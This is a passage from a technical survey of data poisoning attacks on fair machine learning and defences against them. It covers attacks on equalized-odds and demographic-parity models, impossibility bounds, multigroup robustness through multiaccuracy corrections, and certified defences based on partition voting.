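Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, designed an attack around equalized odds. The attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the constraint, and wants to lower overall accuracy. The attack chooses poison one point at a time from a pool of candidates. Each step picks the point (x, y) that maximizes

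$$\epsilon\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\,\Delta_{x,y}(\theta)$$

and then updates a stand-in model. Here ε is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean points, Δ is the equalized-odds gap that the training data would show with all the poison placed at (x, y), and λ sets how much the gap counts. With λ = 0 this becomes an older attack that ignores the constraint.

The table shows the gap on clean test data from COMPAS, a data set on reoffending. The groups are defined by race, and the poison equals 10% of the clean data. The attacker could only select points, not change their features or labels. The models were logistic regressions, and the figures are averages over 100 runs.

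| Training | No poison | Attack that ignores the constraint | Attack adapted to the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.21 | 0.26 | – |
| Tolerance 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Exact equality | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The constraint worked without poison, but the older attack eliminated the benefit of the two strict versions, and the adapted attack made them far less fair than an ordinary model. Letting the attacker flip labels as well helped it little, since the adapted attack then produced gaps of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.55. Flipping randomly chosen labels left the gap at 0.10 or below in all three constrained models.

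Most of the adapted poison fell in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. Unconstrained models fitted almost none of it. A model with a fairness tolerance of 0.01 fitted about 20% of the poison when ε was 0.1 and almost 40% when ε was 0.2, while its accuracy on the clean training data fell. At ε = 0.2, the constrained models were hardly more accurate on test data than a rule that predicts the same label for everyone.

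The constraint also changed which group the same poisoned data harmed more, from the Black minority in the unconstrained model to the white majority in the constrained models. This is a mixed result for a subgroup attacker, because damage to the majority shows up in overall accuracy.

The experiment probably overstates what an attacker could do by selection alone. Chang and colleagues took examples that a model trained on the full data fits badly (hard examples) out of the clean training and test sets and added them to the attacker's pool. This pool therefore contradicted the clean data more than a fresh sample would. Careful selection still mattered, because hard examples picked at random produced gaps of only 0.09 to 0.15 in the constrained models. The attack targeted overall accuracy rather than a chosen subgroup.

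Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, attacked models that had no fairness constraint. They used gradient ascent to adjust the features of poison points, lowering one group's rate of positive decisions and raising the other's. The attack worked even when they built the poison against a substitute model trained on separate data. Their results show that poison can create a disparity, but not whether a fairness constraint would have prevented it.

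In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) pushed ordinary models towards accepting everyone in one group and rejecting everyone in the other. The attacker uses a stand-in model to find people whose predictions break this pattern, then adds copies of them to the training data with labels that fit the pattern. Chan and Tong proved that a related strategy with unlimited poisoned data always produces the full pattern in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class.

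In the paper's experiments, with as many poison points as clean ones, the demographic parity gap rose by 0.11 to 0.79 across three data sets and four kinds of model. But accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and by at least 18 in all but one case. The paper describes this loss of accuracy as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse, but its results with this many poison points don't support that. For logistic regression on COMPAS, accuracy fell by 28 points, which a developer would notice, against 13 for the strongest earlier attack, while the gap rose by 0.77 against 0.61.

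Chan and Tong did not test fairness-constrained models. A demographic parity constraint would rule out the end state of their attack if the group tags were correct and the training data still reflected the population. Constraints can also repair some accidental bias. Chang and colleagues cite a proof by Blum and Stangl that an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from data that under-represent or mislabel one group. The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate classifier for each group, and bias that falls uniformly within the affected group, but a poisoner has no reason to spread the bias uniformly.

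### A trusted sample for fairness

Roh and colleagues proposed FR-Train in 2020 to make a model both fair and resistant to poisoned data. It combines adversarial training with a small trusted sample. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) report in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that it was effective against specific attacks meant to reduce accuracy. That result does not show how well it would work against attacks aimed at fairness or at FR-Train itself.

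The trusted sample would have to include enough members of the small group to reveal a false gap. Estimating a group's rate of positive decisions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 members. If the group is 5% of the population, a random sample needs about 1,900 checked records to include that many. Checking equal opportunity takes twice as many records if only half the group has a positive correct label.

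### Two populations that look the same

The failures of particular methods don't rule out a better one. Konstantinov and Lampert asked what any learner could guarantee from a single data set of unknown quality.

They used the malicious-noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985. It starts with n clean points drawn from the population. Each point is selected independently with probability α, and the attacker replaces the selected points with anything. The attacker knows the population, the remaining points and the learning algorithm, while the learner sees only the corrupted data. This attacker is adaptive by definition but cannot choose which points to replace.

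Let π be the smaller group's share of the population, R(h) the error rate of a classifier h, and D(h) its demographic parity gap, both measured on the clean population. Theorem 1 establishes that there is a finite set of permitted classifiers for which every learner has a bad case. For any learner that must pick from the set, some population and some attacker exist such that, with probability at least one half, the chosen classifier ĥ is worse than another permitted classifier h* on both measures:

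$$R(\hat h) - R(h^*) \ge \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\ 2\pi(1-\pi)\right\}$$

$$D(\hat h) - D(h^*) \ge \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

Neither bound depends on n, so collecting more data of the same quality doesn't lower either one. With α = 1%, the unavoidable excess gap is 0.02 if the groups are equal in size, 0.11 if the smaller group is 5% of the population, and 0.51 if it is 1%. For a small group, the bound is about half of α/π, the number of corrupted points per member of the group, which equals the poison ratio if the attacker aims all the poison at that group.

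Theorem 3 is more troubling for a developer who monitors accuracy, because it gives the same excess gap in a case where the learner's classifier has the lowest error rate of any permitted classifier. Accuracy then doesn't reveal the attack, even to someone who knows the best possible score. (The main text states this bound in the simpler form α/2π, which gives 0.10 for a size of 5% and 0.01 for 50%; the proof gives the sharper figures.)

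The proof constructs two populations that the attacker can make indistinguishable. For α = 1% and π = 5%, each population has four kinds of applicant:

| Kind | Share of population | Correct decision | Group in population 1 | Group in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | accept | larger | larger |
| B | 4.5% | reject | smaller | smaller |
| C | 0.5% | accept | smaller | larger |
| D | 0.5% | accept | larger | smaller |

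The learner may choose between two classifiers that accept A and reject B. One accepts C and rejects D, while the other does the reverse. Each wrongly rejects 0.5% of the population, so they are equally accurate. In population 1, the classifier that accepts C accepts 10% of the smaller group, and the other accepts none of it. Their gaps are 0.89 and 1.00, which differ by the 0.11 in the theorem. In population 2, the classifier that accepts D is fairer.

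The attacker replaces the marked points with more C and D applicants who carry the opposite group tags. Each kind then appears equally often in both groups, and the two populations produce identical data. The learner cannot tell the populations apart, so in at least one of them it picks the less fair classifier with probability one half or more. Every poison point has the correct class label and only its group tag is false, so a filter for wrong class labels would miss it.

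The population in this example is unusual. Even the better classifier has a gap of 0.89, and the learner isn't allowed to use a rule that accepts everyone, which would have no gap. The theorem rules out a better guarantee that holds for all populations and all sets of classifiers, but it doesn't predict how 1% corruption would affect a logistic regression on COMPAS.

Theorem 4, the corresponding result for equal opportunity, allows a more natural case. Suppose qualified members of the smaller group make up 2.5% of the population and qualified members of the larger group make up 47.5%. The proof then gives two equally accurate classifiers, one with a gap of 0.01 and the other 0.20. At α = 1%, no learner can reliably tell which classifier has the smaller gap.

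Konstantinov and Lampert also proved upper bounds that grow at the same rate. One learner simply minimizes the error rate plus λ times the demographic parity gap, both measured on the corrupted data. With enough data and a set of classifiers of limited complexity, its result on the clean population exceeds the lowest possible value of that sum by at most about

$$3\alpha + 2\lambda\cdot\frac{2\alpha}{\pi/3 + \alpha}$$

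For small α, this grows in proportion to α and α/π, as the lower bounds do, so no algorithm can improve on this simple one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

That factor can be large. With α = 1%, π = 5% and λ = 1, the second term is 1.5, but a gap cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. With groups of equal size, the term is 0.23, about eleven times the lower bound. The theorems therefore establish how the problem scales, but they only place the damage at any given level of corruption within a wide range.

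These limits don't apply when the learner has a trusted sample, which gives it a second source of information, or when the attacker is restricted. Konstantinov and Lampert cite earlier methods that recover a fair model when only the labels or only the group tags are corrupted, under explicit assumptions about the form of the corruption.

### Satisfying the constraint at a cost in accuracy

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, took a more optimistic view of the same attacker. They let the learner randomize. For each group, the learner follows a permitted classifier h with probability 1 − p and otherwise accepts with probability q regardless of the applicant. They asked how much accuracy the learner loses on the clean population if it must satisfy a fairness condition exactly on the corrupted data.

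| Fairness condition | What must be equal or hold | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rate of positive decisions | Order α |
| Calibration | In each group, predicted probabilities match actual frequencies | At most order α |
| Equal opportunity | Rate of positive decisions among people who should get one | Order √α |
| Equalized odds | The same, and also among people who should not | Constant |
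| Predictive parity | Share of positive decisions that are correct | Constant |

The calibration result assumes that the learner can regroup its predicted probabilities after the attack. Blum and colleagues also found constant losses (ones that do not shrink towards zero with α) for a stricter form of calibration and for minimax error, which concerns the error of the worst-off group.

Under demographic parity, a learner can repair the effect of an attack by randomizing a small share of its decisions. With 1% corruption, the attacker can shift the measured acceptance rate of a group with a 5% population share by at most 17 percentage points, and that of the other 95% by about 1 point. If this makes a fair classifier look unfair, the learner can override some decisions at random until the measured rates match again. That changes at most 17% of decisions in the small group and 1% in the large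 one, or less than 2% of all decisions.

Equal opportunity reduces accuracy more because the learner may be unable to undo the attacker's shift in a group's measured rate of correct acceptances. The proof uses a group that makes up √α of the population, where α is the fraction of the data the attacker corrupts. When α is 1%, the group is 10% of the population, and the attacker can shift its measured rate by roughly 10 percentage points. If the true rate was close to 100% and the attacker pushes it higher, the learner would have to find the few corrupted points to restore it. Otherwise, the learner must either change around 10% of decisions in the large group to match, or do badly on the small one.

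The constant losses arise when the small group's share is close to α. The attacker can then pair nearly every member with a copy that has the opposite label, so no classifier can do better than guessing on the group. Equalized odds then requires the model to do equally badly on everyone else. This fits the collapse in accuracy that Chang and colleagues observed under the same condition, although they used much more poison and larger groups.

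The two sets of theorems are compatible because they measure fairness on different data. Blum and colleagues measure fairness on the corrupted data and accuracy on the clean population, while Konstantinov and Lampert measure both on the clean population. In the example with a 5% group, a classifier with equal acceptance rates on the corrupted data could have a gap of up to 0.18 on the clean population, which is consistent with the unavoidable gap of 0.11.

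Blum and colleagues describe the earlier work as showing a constant loss of accuracy, but the loss in Theorem 1 is only of order α. For demographic parity, they show that a learner can always meet the condition on corrupted data while losing about that much accuracy. Without randomization, there may be no permitted classifier that is both accurate and meets the condition.

A small loss in overall accuracy can still mean a severe loss for the subgroup under attack, because a small group barely affects overall accuracy. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their learner can sometimes keep optimal overall accuracy even when almost all information about the small group is lost.

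Their results also assume that at least one permitted classifier is perfectly fair on the clean population, that data are unlimited, and that the model may use group membership when it makes decisions. The last assumption fails wherever a developer cannot collect group membership data. The rates describe how the worst case changes with α, so they don't give the loss for a particular model and data set.

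### Learners that decide subgroup by subgroup

Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems apply to every learner, but they use a population constructed to suit the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit for one type of learner that holds on any data set drawn from a mixture of subgroups.

The population in their Theorem 7.1 consists of k non-overlapping subgroups, and the learner knows which subgroup each point belongs to. There are two possible labels, and the learner must give every point in a subgroup the same one. Such a learner is locally dependent if its decision for a subgroup depends only on the labels of training points in that subgroup. It chooses the label that makes the fewest errors on those points, which is the majority label.

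The smallest of k subgroups contains at most n/k of the n training points. The attacker copies each point in this subgroup with the opposite label. The subgroup then has equal numbers of each label, and nothing in the data shows which half is false. According to the theorem, n/k poison points are enough to make the learner more likely than not to return a different classifier. Strictly, the copies only produce a tie, which one more false label would break.

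For n = 50,000 and k = 100, that is 500 points, or 1% of the training set. Far fewer are often enough, because subgroups differ in size. If the smallest subgroup makes up 0.1% of the population, it will have about 50 training points, and 100 poison points will almost certainly be enough. The theorem of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues concerns the loss as a signal, but here no rule based on the subgroup's labels can help.

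Feldman showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and linear models with very many parameters behave in this local way, and conjectured that neural networks do too. Gupta and colleagues found that subgroup poisoning harms larger models more, which gives the conjecture some support.

Jagielski and colleagues note that the theorem may not apply to real models, which share parameters across subgroups and so may not decide each subgroup separately. The results of their own attacks support this: some subgroups were hard to damage, and none fell to 0% accuracy even at a poison ratio of 2. The theorem therefore doesn't show that n/k points would flip a subgroup in an ordinary network.

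The other way to avoid this limit is to use human input, since the theorem covers only purely algorithmic defences. A carefully annotated validation set could reveal which of two conflicting labels is true. But the defender would need to know which subgroups an attacker might choose and have checked examples from each, which brings the costs described for trusted samples in filtering.

Under local dependence, the decision for each subgroup depends only on that subgroup's labels, so poison in one subgroup cannot change the decision for any other. A defender who cannot protect the attacked subgroup may still be able to keep the damage from spreading to other subgroups, which is the aim of multigroup robustness.

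## Keeping corruption in one group from harming others

Training on each subgroup's data separately keeps corruption in one subgroup from affecting the others, but data about one subgroup then cannot improve predictions for another. In *Multigroup Robustness*, Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) looked for training methods that use all the data and still confine the damage. A method is multigroup robust if corruption shifts a group's average prediction by no more than the amount of corruption inside that group.

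Standard training does not keep corruption in one group from harming others. In an example by Hu and colleagues, half the population has label 0 and half has label 1. The developer must choose between a model that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1, and standard training picks whichever label is more common in the data. In a random sample of 10,000 points, the number of 1s falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time, so flipping 100 labels is nearly always enough to reverse the majority. This changes every prediction, even in groups whose labels are all intact. Overall accuracy stays near 50%, so it does not reveal the attack.

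A separate model for each group would prevent this, but that becomes impractical with many overlapping groups.

### What the definition requires

Labels are 0 or 1, and the model's output p(x) is the predicted probability of a 1. Let S be a clean training set of n points whose inputs come at random from the population. The attacker turns S into S′ by changing labels and by adding or deleting points. Training produces the model p from S and p′ from S′. The developer has listed the groups to protect in advance. The method is multigroup robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the inputs, every listed group C satisfies

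$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}[x\in C]\big]\Big| \le \frac{1}{n}\Big|\sum_{S} y\,\mathbf{1}[x\in C]-\sum_{S'} y'\,\mathbf{1}[x'\in C]\Big| + \frac{|(S\,\triangle\,S')\cap C|}{n}+\varepsilon$$

The left side is the change in the group's mean prediction multiplied by the group's share of the population. The difference between the sums on the right is the change in the number of 1 labels in the group. The next term is the number of points the attacker added to or deleted from the group, and ε is a tolerance.

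The inequality must hold for every possible S′ at once, so it covers an attacker who has seen the data and knows the algorithm. It also sets no limit on the number of corrupted points. Most earlier theory, including the malicious-noise model, caps the attacker's share of the data. Hu and colleagues point out that such a cap does not distinguish corruption concentrated in one group from corruption spread over everyone.

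### Matching every group's average

Their method relies on multiaccuracy, a fairness property that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A multiaccurate model's average prediction is close to the average outcome in every listed group:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p(x))\,\mathbf{1}[x\in C]\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

If p matches the group averages in the clean data and p′ matches those in the corrupted data, the two models can differ on a group only as far as the data on that group differ. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues adds this property to any existing training method:

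1. Train a model on the data in the usual way.
2. For each listed group, add up p(x) − y over the group's members in the training set and divide by n.
3. If the result for some group is above ε, lower every prediction in that group by ε. If it is below −ε, raise them by ε. Keep all predictions between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same data until every group is within the tolerance.

The corrections don't cost accuracy on the training data, because each one lowers the mean squared error. If a group makes up a share s of the training set and step 2 gives an error e for it, the squared error falls by at least

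$$2\varepsilon|e| - s\varepsilon^2 \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2 \;=\; \varepsilon^2$$

The squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot become negative, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/ε² corrections. With a large enough clean sample, the final model's squared error on the population exceeds the original model's by at most 2ε. This guarantee doesn't extend to poisoned data, because the corrections then reduce the error measured against false labels.

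Earlier multiaccuracy algorithms used fresh data for each correction. Reusing the same data guarantees that the final model matches the averages of one fixed data set, but the proof must then connect that data set to the population. The usual arguments assume that the training data are random draws, and poisoned data are not. Hu and colleagues instead count the models that the algorithm could return. The algorithm starts from one of the base method's possible models and makes a limited number of corrections, each chosen from a limited set. With enough clean inputs, the sample averages are close to the population averages for all these models at once, including whichever one the attacker leads the algorithm to return.

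Uniform convergence arguments like this one hold up unusually well under corruption. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) studied an attacker who sees the clean data and may only add correctly labelled points. Even this attacker could raise the expected error of one algorithm, which is close to optimal on clean data, to 25%. The guarantee for standard training, which relies on uniform convergence, stayed the same however many points the attacker added.

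### Why the model must follow false labels too

Hu and colleagues also proved that multiaccuracy is close to necessary. A method that ignores the data and always returns the same model is perfectly robust, so they added the mild requirement that the average prediction over the whole population match the average label.

If all the training inputs were labelled 0, the method would have to predict close to 0 overall, and therefore in every sizeable group. If 30% of the real labels in one such group are 1, then because the method is robust, restoring the real labels can raise the group's mean prediction to at most about 30%. Starting instead with every label set to 1, restoring the real labels can lower the mean prediction to no less than about 30%. The group's mean prediction on the real data must therefore be about 30%.

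The argument holds regardless of where the labels came from. If an attacker has flipped labels until 60% of the group's labels are 1, the same two steps show that the group's mean prediction must be about 60%. So no algorithm can satisfy the definition and also resist label flipping inside a group.

The corrections can even make an attack succeed that had failed against the base model. Suppose a group has 200 of 10,000 training points, all correctly labelled 0, and the attacker adds 400 copies labelled 1. Data from similar groups keep the base model's predictions for this group at 0.3, so it still classifies the group correctly. But the group's average label is 0.67, so with ε = 0.005 the algorithm raises the predictions to about 0.58, and the model misclassifies the whole group.

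A defender with a trusted sample could run the corrections on that sample instead. The targets would then be true averages, whatever the attacker had done to the base model. But the trusted sample again has to be large. Estimating the average of a 2% group to within 10 percentage points takes about 4,800 randomly chosen records. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that weaker labels can replace clean ones in such corrections, though its experiments involved no attacker.

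### Tests on census records

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2024 on 2018 census survey data from Louisiana. The main task was to predict whether each of 20,667 people earned more than $50,000, and the listed groups were combinations of race and sex. In one experiment, they relabelled a growing share of the low-earning white men as high earners. Logistic regression, nearest-neighbour models and a small neural network then overestimated the incomes of white women, Black men and Black women, whose labels were unchanged. With the algorithm's corrections, the errors for these groups stayed close to zero at every level of corruption, and accuracy was about the same as without them.

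The other experiment, which was closer to a subpopulation attack, targeted white women using only data about white men. Hu and colleagues clustered a separate sample, found the clusters that contained white women, and took the low-earning white men from those clusters. They relabelled these men as high earners and added up to ten copies of each to the training set. One or two copies were enough to distort the same three kinds of model, and the corrections again removed the distortion.

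Decision trees needed no correction. Race and sex were among the features, so an unrestricted tree could separate the groups. XGBoost, which combines many trees, was also largely robust without correction. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) similarly reports that some uncorrected models for tabular data already had little group-wise error, although corrections generally reduced it further.

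Logistic regression had the same features but still failed, possibly because it had no features for combinations of race and sex. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) note in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* that fitting such a model automatically makes it multiaccurate for the groups that its features describe. With separate features for race and sex, its average prediction matches the average label for white people and for women, but not necessarily for white women. False labels on white men raise the average label for white people, and part of that increase carries over to the model's predictions for white women. If this explanation is right, adding a feature for each combination of race and sex would give much of the same protection without any corrections.

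The experiments provide little evidence about small groups. Hu and colleagues measured error as in step 2, dividing by the size of the whole test set instead of the group. Asian residents made up 2% of the income data, so even a model that was wrong about all of them would have had a measured error of only 0.02 for that group. Hu and colleagues therefore left the group out of the main comparisons. None of the attacks was designed with the corrections in mind, and none was judged by the harm it did to the group that contained the poison.

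### How much the guarantee allows

For a group that makes up 2% of 10,000 training points, flipping 100 of its 200 labels from 0 to 1 changes the label term by 100/10,000, or 0.01. Dividing by the group's share gives the permitted shift in its mean prediction:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.02}=0.5$$

A tolerance of ε = 0.01 allows another 0.5 of shift, so the bound already permits the largest possible shift, from 0 to 1. Each added point with the label 1 counts twice, once as a label and once as a point. A poison ratio of 0.5, the lowest in most of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, therefore makes the bound uninformative for the attacked group.

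The tolerance also weakens the protection against spillover. For the algorithm above, the theorem gives a total tolerance of (3 + m/n)ε, where m is the size of the corrupted training set. This is 4ε if the attacker only flips labels, and it grows if the attacker adds points anywhere. With ε = 0.01, the bound on the shift in a 2% group's mean prediction is 4 × 0.01/0.02 = 2, which is too loose to rule out any shift, even if all the group's own points are clean.

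A smaller ε requires far more data. With k listed groups and a base method that can return |P| different models, the proof needs

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|P|\,(2k)^{1/\varepsilon^2+1}}{\delta}$$

For small ε this is roughly ln(2k)/(2ε⁴). Six groups and ε = 0.01 require about 124 million points. With the 20,667 income records, ε cannot go below about 0.09 even if the base model is fixed in advance. The total tolerance is then about 0.35, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any group smaller than 35% of the population. The census experiments do show protection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at that sample size.

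These sample sizes are sufficient, but a better proof might lower them. On clean data, stronger properties need far fewer samples. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies models that are multiaccurate and also calibrated over the whole population, meaning that among people given the same predicted probability, the average outcome equals that probability. It shows that the required sample grows as 1/ε^2.5 for moderate numbers of groups if the model may randomize its predictions. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within every listed group, needs about 1/ε³ samples, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 100,000 and 1 million samples, compared with 100 million for 1/ε⁴. Both results assume random draws from the population, so they don't carry over to poisoned data.

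Increasing the number of listed groups from six to 1,000 only triples the required sample, while halving ε multiplies it by 16. A defender could therefore list many clusters as well as demographic groups, provided they are large and the model can identify their members from the input.

An adaptive poisoner would look for a cluster that is missing from the list. Suppose the cluster is a tenth of a listed group, and poison planted in a different group raises the cluster's predictions by 0.5, so the listed group's average rises by 0.05. If that exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm lowers every prediction in the listed group by about 0.05. The cluster's predictions are still about 0.45 too high, and those for the rest of the group are now slightly too low. An audit that searches for badly served groups could find such a cluster and add it to the list, but only if the audit data are sound.

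Averages can also hide errors within a listed group. If 100 of the 200 members have the label 1 and 100 have the label 0, an attacker can flip all 200 labels without changing the number of 1s or adding any points. The definition then counts no corruption in the group at all, and a model that gets every member wrong can still satisfy it. (Certificates, by contrast, protect single predictions.)

Multiaccuracy is a weak property even on clean data. Casacuberta and colleagues constructed a case in which a simple rule predicts the labels with 75% accuracy, yet a multiaccurate model's outputs contain no usable information about them. If the model is also calibrated over the whole population, it can be turned into a classifier about as accurate as the best rule on the list. But on poisoned data, calibration also fits the model to the false labels.

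### Extensions since 2024

*Multigroup Robustness* covers only two-class problems, and no published work seems to test its algorithm against an attacker who adapts to the list of groups. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) develops the theory in another direction, replacing overlapping groups with separate learning tasks. The attacker can rewrite all the data for fewer than half of the tasks and leaves the rest untouched. The paper's algorithms combine the gradients from all the tasks in a way that resists outliers.

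*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) links multiaccuracy to overall accuracy, using a list of candidate classification rules instead of groups. Suppose one of the rules is correct and the attacker changes the labels on a share η of the population. A multiaccurate model that draws each answer at random, using its predicted probabilities, errs on at most η + ε of the population, which Blanc proved is optimal. Models that always give the same answer to the same input can do no better than 2η in the worst case, where two rules disagree about a single input that accounts for 2η of the population and the attacker flips half of its labels. The data then fit both rules equally well, so a fixed answer may be wrong on the full 2η, while a random answer is wrong on half of it.

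Blanc left open whether an efficient algorithm could reach the optimal error against an attacker who replaces whole points instead of just labels. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives such an algorithm, built on repeated standard training. It requires a clean sample of inputs, which can be unlabeled.

Like SEVER's guarantee, these results limit only the error over the whole population. If the disputed input is a group that makes up 2% of the population, flipping half its labels corrupts only 1% of the data. A model with fixed answers may then misclassify the entire group, and even the optimal randomized model misclassifies half of it.

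## Certified defences: voting ensembles and differential privacy

A certificate covers one prediction at a time instead of limiting the average error over a population. It proves that the prediction cannot change if the attacker controls at most a stated number of training points. The proof holds for every attack within that limit, including attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. Unlike multigroup robustness, a certificate needs no list of groups.

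### One poison point, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates by training many models on separate data. A fixed rule splits the training set into k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by k and takes the remainder, so the part an image is assigned to depends only on the image itself. The developer trains one model on each part, and the k models vote on every new input. Training must be deterministic so that an unaltered part always produces the same model.

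Adding or deleting a training point alters one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up. The worst a poison point can do is turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which cuts the margin by 2. The prediction therefore stands against any r added or deleted points if

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

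where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A vote of 620 to 380 gives a certificate of 120 points, or 119 if ties go to the runner-up. No certificate can exceed k/2.

More parts allow larger certificates but leave each model less data to learn from. The table shows the 2020 results on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the largest attack against which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified. The last two columns cover a variant for attackers who can only flip labels. In that variant, every model learns first from all the images without their labels, then from the labels in its own part.

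| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate (points) | Accuracy, label-flip variant | Median certificate (flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The label-flip variant does far better, but it covers only attackers who change existing labels, such as the one in Gupta and colleagues' work. It does not cover Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who adds data points.

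Later voting methods can certify more predictions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into kd smaller parts and gives each part to d of kd models, so each model still sees about 1/k of the data. A poison point now reaches d models, but the certificate accounts for how those models already vote, because poisoning a model that already votes for the runner-up cannot narrow the winner's margin. The share of test images that were correctly classified and certified rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on handwritten digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 gain, from 46.4% to 50.3% against 10 poison points, required 1,600 models instead of 50.

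*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting in which every model chooses between the two leading classes, including models that first voted for another class. This improved on finite aggregation by as much as 4.79, 4.73 and 3.54 points on the same three data sets. With only two classes, the second round repeats the first, so the method adds nothing for a task like income prediction.

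### One prediction or a whole slice

Certifying each prediction separately understates how well a model holds up over a set of inputs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker has enough poison to flip either of two predictions but not both. Neither prediction has a certificate, yet accuracy on the pair cannot fall below 50%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and a single poison point, counting certified images guarantees an accuracy of 67.9%, while a direct calculation guarantees 68.8%. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) computes such joint guarantees for larger attacks. In one of its tests on 10,000 inputs, the number of predictions guaranteed to survive rose from 2,737 to 3,621.

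A joint guarantee over a slice suits subpopulation attacks, since the attacker has to flip many predictions with the same poison. For a tight cluster, it will probably add little to separate guarantees for each prediction, because if each model gives every member the same vote, any poison that flips one prediction flips the rest.

### What a small subgroup gets

If the training data is split into 1,000 parts and one model is trained on each, a subgroup with 50 members in the data can appear in the training sets of at most 50 models, or 5%. The other models, at least 950, base their predictions for the subgroup entirely on data from everyone else.

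If the general pattern also holds for the subgroup, the vote might be 900 to 100 for the right answer. Even 400 poison points, eight for every member of the subgroup, cannot overturn that vote, a much stronger guarantee than any filter offers. If the general pattern is a poor guide to the subgroup, the vote might be 520 to 480. The certificate would then cover only 20 poison points, a poison ratio of 0.4, and most of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks used a higher ratio.

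The general pattern can also be wrong for the subgroup, as it is for waterbirds on land. The vote might then be 950 to 50 for the wrong answer, with a certificate of about 450 training points. The certificate is valid, but it applies to a wrong prediction, so adding 400 correctly labelled examples of the subgroup would not fix the error.

Using fewer parts doesn't solve the problem. Since no certificate exceeds k/2, covering a poison ratio of ρ against a subgroup with m members takes at least 2ρm parts. The average number of members in each part is then

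$$\frac{m}{k} \le \frac{1}{2\rho}$$

At a ratio of 1, the average model has trained on at most half a subgroup member, and at a ratio of 2, at most a quarter. These limits don't depend on the subgroup's size. A voting certificate can therefore cover attacks of the usual strength only where models classify the subgroup correctly after training on almost none of its members.

For learners that decide subgroup by subgroup, voting weakens the defence. If the 950 uninformed votes split evenly, the 50 informed ones give a margin of 50 and a certificate of 25 points. An attacker would need 50 false labels to bring a single model trained on all the data to a tie.

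Other methods might not do much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n examples to get an input right, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poison points. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal to within a constant factor. A sample needs about 1/π examples to include one member of a subgroup with population share π. If the learner needs such an example to get the subgroup right, the number of poison points a defence can tolerate is of order πN, which is the size of the subgroup in the training data.

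Levine and Feizi saw a mild version of this problem on traffic signs photographed in widely varying light. Evening out the contrast raised accuracy by 2.6 points with 50 parts and helped much more with 100. They think smaller parts were more likely to lack some lighting conditions for some signs.

### Certified rates by group

Published results for voting ensembles do not seem to break certified rates down by class or demographic group. Some results for simpler models do, and they show large gaps.

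*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) reports that when an attacker can flip 0.4% of the COMPAS training labels (about 18 of 4,629), its method certifies 50.4% of predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. The method is conservative, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. But random changes to the training data also overturned more predictions about Black people, probably because the tree's best split separated the two outcomes less cleanly for them than for White women.

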